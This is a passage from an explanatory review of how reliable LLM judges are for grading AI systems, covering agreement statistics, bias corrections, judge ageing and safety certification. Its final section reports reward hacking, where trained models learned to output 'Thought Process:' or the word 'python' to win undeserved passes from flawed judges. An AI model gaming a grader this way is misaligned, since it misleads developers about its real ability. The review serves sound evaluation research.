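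The fourth assumption, that model judges are cost-effective, leaves out effects on other people, such as crowd workers' lost income and the models' energy use. These effects matter, but they don't make a verdict less accurate. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can also spare people from grading traumatic material.

Their paper critically reviews commonly cited work. It shows that researchers make these assumptions and that each can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they fail. The first assumption is probably the easiest to test, but the test still depends on what the human grades mean.

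### Graders who have good reason to differ

Human graders can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the question allows more than one reasonable answer. The researchers in TASTE, for example, agreed with each other barely more than half the time before discussing the proposals. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a single grader considers several ratings reasonable but has to choose one.

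Suppose ten people decide whether each of two comments is toxic. For the first comment, two are sure that it is and eight are sure that it isn't. For the second, all ten think either answer is reasonable, depending on what "toxic" means, and two happen to choose "yes". The votes are identical, but a website that wants to remove any comment most people think could reasonably be called toxic should remove only the second.

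Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask graders to select every rating they consider reasonable. They prove that, under their model of how people choose, nobody can recover these fuller ratings from single choices unless the instructions tell graders what to choose when several ratings seem reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option would be enough in this example, as long as graders know to choose it when both answers are reasonable.

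Whether people can give more than one answer can affect which judge an evaluator chooses. On a toxicity task with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people when everyone had to choose one answer, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the ratings allowed more than one answer, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. That is close to the worst case reported in the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models and 11 tasks. It found that judges chosen the usual way, by agreement on single answers, performed up to 31% worse.

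When a judge and a person disagree, they may only have labeled an unclear case differently. The evaluator has to decide how to treat such cases, and the answer may depend on the use. A children's website might remove every comment that could reasonably count as toxic, while a forum for political debate might remove only the clear cases.

### When the people are wrong

Human graders sometimes miss the right answer. Zheng and colleagues showed graders GPT-4's verdict when it differed from their own. The graders considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, so some of the disagreements were probably human errors. But the graders had just read GPT-4's argument and saw no equally fluent argument for their original choice. A better check would give another person both verdicts without saying which came from the model.

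Human errors also limit what a high rate of agreement can show. Suppose each verdict is a pass or a fail, and people are right 85% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them 85% of the time. A judge that was also right 85% of the time, but made its mistakes independently, would agree with them 74.5% of the time. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as they did would agree with them 100% of the time. Agreement above 85% therefore means that the judge shares some of the people's mistakes.

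One response is to test judges without human grades. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that human labels bring human bias into these tests, and offer SAGE, a set of tests that measure only a judge's consistency. One checks whether the judge's pairwise preferences are stable, and another checks whether they are transitive, so that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Failing these tests is a good reason to distrust a judge, but passing them isn't enough to trust it, because an examiner who marks history essays by length would pass both.

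### Procedures for testing a judge

Several recent proposals combine these checks. Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum of five steps before using a judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar statistic alongside raw agreement.
2. Show every pair in both orders and measure the position bias.
3. Repeat the verdicts at least three times at temperature zero, without reusing stored answers.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
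5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The fifth step mostly combines the second and third, and 0.10 is a fairly arbitrary limit. The fourth is the most useful addition, because testing on MT-Bench alone would have missed Llama's weakness on JudgeBench. But an evaluator whose task resembles neither benchmark still needs human grades from that task.

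*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit that Google outlined in October 2026. The first is to score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Google treats large variation as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous, although a high sampling temperature could also cause it. The second is to measure how well the judge agrees with human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The third is to use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two different models score the same output. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right, because able models tend to make the same mistakes.

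Neither procedure defines how much agreement is enough. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test does, by checking whether the model matches the other graders about as well as an individual person does. They tried six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with at least one prompt on nine of the datasets. This is encouraging, but with up to 24 combinations to choose from, some may pass by luck. Anyone who picks the best combination should test it again on new items.

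That test needs the same people to grade all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. For each item, it draws several human grades at random and replaces one of them with the model's. It repeats this many times with different samples of items and compares agreement within the mixed panels to agreement within the all-human panels. The model passes if including it doesn't lower agreement by more than a set margin. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

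Both tests use human grades as the standard, so a model that makes the same mistakes as the graders can pass. *AltRA-Test* also reports that about 100 items are often enough, but the number needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If only ten of the 100 answers are wrong and the judge catches eight of them, its true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. An evaluator who needs the judge to catch bad answers should include many more of them in the test.

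A test result can also go out of date. Companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues warn, so a judge that passes in March may behave differently by June. Whoever runs the evaluation can check for this by keeping a set of human-graded answers and having the judge regrade them every few months.

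## How a judge's errors change the results

A judge that agrees well with human graders still makes mistakes. Premise 5 is that there are too few of them to matter. How many would matter depends on how the evaluator uses the verdicts.

### The observed pass rate

Evaluators often report the share of a system's answers that a judge passes. Let p be the share that are actually right, t the judge's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. The judge passes a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

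observed pass rate = t·p + f·(1 − p)

A lenient judge might pass 95% of right answers (t = 0.95) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.40). If a system gets 70 answers out of 100 right, this judge will pass, on average, 66.5 of the right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, for a score of 78.5%. A system that is right 80% of the time will score 84%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the systems has shrunk from 10 points to 5.5.

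When t and f are the same for both systems, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by t − f, which is 0.55 here. The better system still scores higher on average, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. With separate random samples of answers from each system, the evaluator would need about 2.7 times as many answers as with an error-free judge to detect this gap with the same confidence.

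Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a lenient judge gives a system too high a score when its true accuracy is below a certain point, and too low a score above it. That point is f / (f + 1 − t), where f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and t is the share of correct answers it accepts. For a judge with f at about 40% and t at 95%, the point is about 89%, and a perfect system would score only 95%.

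Solving the formula for p gives

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (t − f)

For the first system, the correction gives the true figure, (0.785 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.70. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works for any judge with t above f, if the evaluator knows both rates and they apply to the system being graded.

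### Errors that differ between systems

Now suppose that the judge passes 60% of the first system's wrong answers but still only 40% of the second's. The first system scores 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 84.5%, slightly above the better system's 84%. Collecting more answers would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

Self-preference, shared errors and the kinds of mistakes a system makes can all produce a difference like this. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judges with 15 models. Which model wrote an answer only mildly affected how often judges accepted right answers, but judges accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from stronger models. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently, whereas weak ones often contradict themselves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a judge whose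 rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the graded model got stronger.

This tendency favours the stronger system, whereas the shared errors that Kim and colleagues studied led judges to overrate weaker ones, so an evaluator can't assume the direction of the bias. The bias may even go unnoticed because the result looks right. If the judge in the example passed 60% of the second system's errors and 40% of the first's, the gap would be 9.5 points, close to the true 10.

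A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two systems in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misstate a system's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. The errors for two systems can go in opposite directions, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true gap is above 2(1 − r), which is 30 points for a judge with 85% agreement. To guarantee the right order for two systems that are two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%.

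This is a worst case, and a real judge's two kinds of mistakes partly cancel out, but they can still reverse the ranking of two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate by the answer key, but 12.7 points less accurate according to one judge, Mistral Large, and 11.5 points less accurate according to another, Gemma 4 31B. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, with a t − f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

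### Correcting a judge with human labels

Without an answer key, an evaluator can estimate t and f by having people grade a sample of the answers the judge graded. Lee and colleagues simulated this for a judge with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost always missed it.

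They also tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. It removed most of the bias in the win rates of all six models, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide on average, far too wide to separate similar models.

Since people have to grade some answers to correct the judge's verdicts, the evaluator could instead use those grades directly and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction makes better use of the grades. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, its accuracy must be above about 85% for the correction to be better, even with unlimited verdicts. At 90% accuracy, the correction is better only for systems whose true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark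 for judges, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, adds a correction instead of dividing by t − f:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge passes 78.5% of all answers, and on the labelled sample it passes 79% while people pass 71%. Subtracting that 8-point difference from 78.5% gives an estimate of 70.5%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the human ones, and uses only the human labels if the judge is useless.

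*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds prediction-powered inference more precise. The difference is large for the lenient judge above. With 200 human labels, a huge number of verdicts and a system that is 70% correct, the standard errors are roughly:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.2 points |
| Dividing by t − f | 4.2 points |
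| PPI++ | 2.6 points |

Dividing by t − f makes the estimate less precise than it would be without the judge. PPI++ helps, but only about as much as 120 more human labels would.

Lee and colleagues defend the division because it still works when the share of right answers differs between the labelled sample and the set being scored. Prediction-powered inference generally needs labels from the same population as that set. This difference matters to evaluators who collect labels once and reuse them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The study used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs, and it acknowledges that this assumes the rates are constant across all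 of them.

Reusing one correction for several systems can do real damage. In the biology comparison, Fiedler tried three ways of correcting Gemma's apparent lead, which should have been +4.8 points:

| Correction | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Division, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Division, separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

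The shared correction made the error much worse. Its results match the raw gaps divided by Qwen's t − f, such as −12.7 / 0.38 ≈ −33, so it magnified the bias it should have removed. Using separate rates avoided a confident mistake, but the intervals were at least about 100 points wide. Only PPI++ got the sign right, and it overstated the lead by about nine points. With a judge this poor, no correction is a good substitute for more human labels.

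If a judge's errors are equal across systems, one set of labels is therefore enough to correct them all. Otherwise each system needs its own labels, and checking whether the errors are equal also takes some separate labels for each. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reduces the cost by choosing, as votes come in, which pairs of models people compare next. With a good judge, the evaluator can sample expensive or unpopular models less often. But unless the judge is perfect, people must still vote on some comparisons of every kind for the results to stay reliable.

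### The limit on saving labels

How much human work could the best possible correction save? Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels, no method that is right on average is more precise than PPI++. At best, it multiplies the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then show that r² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the graded model is right, as long as that agreement is at least 50%. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed, however many free verdicts it gives.

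Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and r² is about 0.44, so each human label used with the judge is as informative as 1.8 labels without it. If the judge instead accepts every answer, it is still right 90% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

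The bound matters most for the newest models because they may be better than every available judge. As models improve, a judge must be more accurate to avoid the bound. Even a judge with 97% agreement is subject to it if the model it grades is right 98% of the time. Having the new model judge itself wouldn't necessarily help, since it may be no better at judging than at answering.

Comparing a judge's agreement with a model's score makes sense only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. When checking is much easier, as with a proof in Lean, a judge can save more human labels. A good reference answer can also make checking easier. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general result, that a judge making a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. To cut human labels tenfold, a judge must therefore make at most a fifth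 as many mistakes as the model it grades.

Actual savings were usually smaller than the bound allows. On MMLU and MT-Bench, they stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no increased savings somewhat, but not above two for frontier models. Choosing labels separately within groups of similar questions rarely raised them above two either. These experiments used models from 2024. A current judge would save more when evaluating those models, but that wouldn't help someone evaluating a model released this week.

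The theorem also covers only methods whose estimates are right on average. An evaluator who accepts some bias can use far fewer labels. Accepting bias may be reasonable for a rough comparison, but it is harder to justify when the systems' scores are a point or two apart.

### How trained judges age

Developers often train small models specifically to judge, using answers from the models available at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges judge answers from newer models. They collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from four older or smaller models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five newer or larger ones, which solved 42% to 50%. As in JudgeBench, each test pair had a right and a wrong answer by the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one in both orders.

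Nine judges, made by training three models with three methods each, all did worse on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker ones', by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of this drop may be unrelated to age, because a pair requires a question that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and for a stronger model these are probably harder questions.

Retraining gives better evidence of ageing, because it compares judges on the same test. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers beat those trained on the weaker ones' by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gain was at most 2 points for judges that learned only by imitating good verdicts, and at least 4 for those that also learned by comparing good verdicts with bad ones. The newer judges did about as well as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, where their scores changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points. Replacing an old judge therefore needn't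 spoil comparisons with older systems, though it is safer to regrade those systems with the new judge.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions absent from their training than on new models' answers to familiar questions, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer who tests a trained judge on familiar questions could therefore considerably overestimate how well it will do on new ones.

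The judges in this study had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, and its "newer" models are now old. The drops may therefore differ in size for a leading model that grades from instructions alone. Such a judge can also become less accurate without changing, because the mistakes it has to catch become more subtle.

### When a judge helps build the system

Judges can also stop being useful when developers build them into the systems they grade. In an earlier example, a model was right 60% of the time, and its checker accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raised accuracy to 82%. If the same checker then graded those answers and gave the same verdicts, it would pass all of them. Filtering did improve accuracy, but readers couldn't tell by how much from the score of 100%.

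Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, measured how a judge's errors affected the results of a competition in which search systems ranked passages by relevance to a query. A language model judge called UMBRELA had ordered the 75 entries much as human assessors had, and its makers concluded that it could replace them. But one team had designed an entry to exploit this kind of grading by ranking passages with a language model's relevance judgments. UMBRELA placed that entry fifth, while the human assessors placed it 28th.

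Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA's judgments to reorder its results. The systems consistently improved by human standards, but UMBRELA scored twelve of them above 0.95 out of 1, while people scored the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that UMBRELA and people ranked in opposite orders rose from about 8% to 18%. Among the top five, it was about 70%.

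The result for the top five is uncertain, because people had graded only 27 queries and the systems had similar scores. The simulation is also extreme, since every system used exactly the same verdicts that were later used to grade it. The inflated scores are harder to dismiss. Using the judge does improve a team's system, so the team can get inflated scores without cheating.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this can happen gradually across a field. Researchers confirm that a judge agrees with people on current systems. Developers then build the judge into their systems because it improves them, and the earlier test no longer describes the systems on the leaderboard. The essay argues that panels of judges or varied prompts won't solve this, because developers can build those in too. That may be too pessimistic about a judge that organisers keep secret, though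 a secret judge may still share much of its training text with the public ones. The essay's proposed remedy is to collect new human judgments of the current entries in every round.

### Errors that different uses can tolerate

The same judge can be good enough for one job and dangerous in another:

| Use | Less harmful errors | More harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting drafts for a person to read | Passing poor drafts | Rejecting rare good ones |
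| Ranking systems | Errors equally common for every system | Errors that favour one system |
| Certifying a safety property | Errors at a precisely known rate | Missed failures, or errors at an uncertain rate |
| Supplying a training signal | Random errors | Wrong passes that a model can learn to trigger |

The lenient judge from the start of this section would be quite useful for sorting. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are good. The judge passes 19 of these and 32 poor ones, so an editor reads 51 drafts instead of 100 and misses one good draft. Most of those 51 are poor, but the editor will notice that. The same judge is tolerable for ranking systems only if the systems differ greatly in quality or it is equally lenient toward each system's errors.

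Certifying safety is much more demanding. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a judge and a small set of human labels to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. If a passing verdict means "safe", a model exactly at the limit should have this share of its answers rejected:

(1 − t) + (t − f) × limit

Suppose the limit on unsafe answers is 5%, and the judge rejects 90% of unsafe answers (t) and 2% of safe ones (f). A model at the limit would have 6.4% of its answers rejected. The evaluator has to set the passing threshold below that rejection rate to allow for chance and for uncertainty about t and f. With 10,000 verdicts and human labels for 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, the threshold is about 4.2% under Feng and colleagues' formula. A model would need a true failure rate below about 2.5% to be more likely than not to pass. If the evaluator knew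 t and f exactly, a true failure rate of 4.5% would be low enough.

For rare failures, this approach can be worse than having no judge. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 answers, the judge might reject 2% of a flawless model's answers and 2.09% of the answers from a model at the limit. The evaluator would then need nearly 70,000 human-labelled safe answers to measure the judge's false alarms precisely enough for even a 50% chance of certifying the flawless model. People could instead check about 3,000 random answers and certify the model if they found no failures. The judge would be more useful for finding suspicious answers for people to examine.

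In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely, so a judge's mistakes affect what the model does next. If the judge's errors are random, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, by t − f. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment they review, Qwen2.5 7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B was less robust, and its training collapsed at 30%.

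*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance in programming. The best score was 0.892 when the checker made 5% errors of each kind and 0.869 when it made 30%. At 50%, where the verdicts carry no information, it was 0.781. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers grew. Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the kind of error. The wrong references in the second study came from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors the model already tended to make.

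The worst errors in a judge are those that the model being trained can learn to trigger. In another experiment in the review, a checker also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The model ended training with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In a less artificial case, a language model judge tended to pass answers that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". An error like this might be too rare to notice when the judge is tested on ordinary answers, but training makes it common.

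Using a more accurate judge can reduce how much a model learns to exploit the judge's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges for training models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, rewards kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o mini lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Even with 92% agreement at the start, a model trained for longer could still learn to produce something the judge wrongly rewards, so developers need to keep checking verdicts on the model's latest answers.
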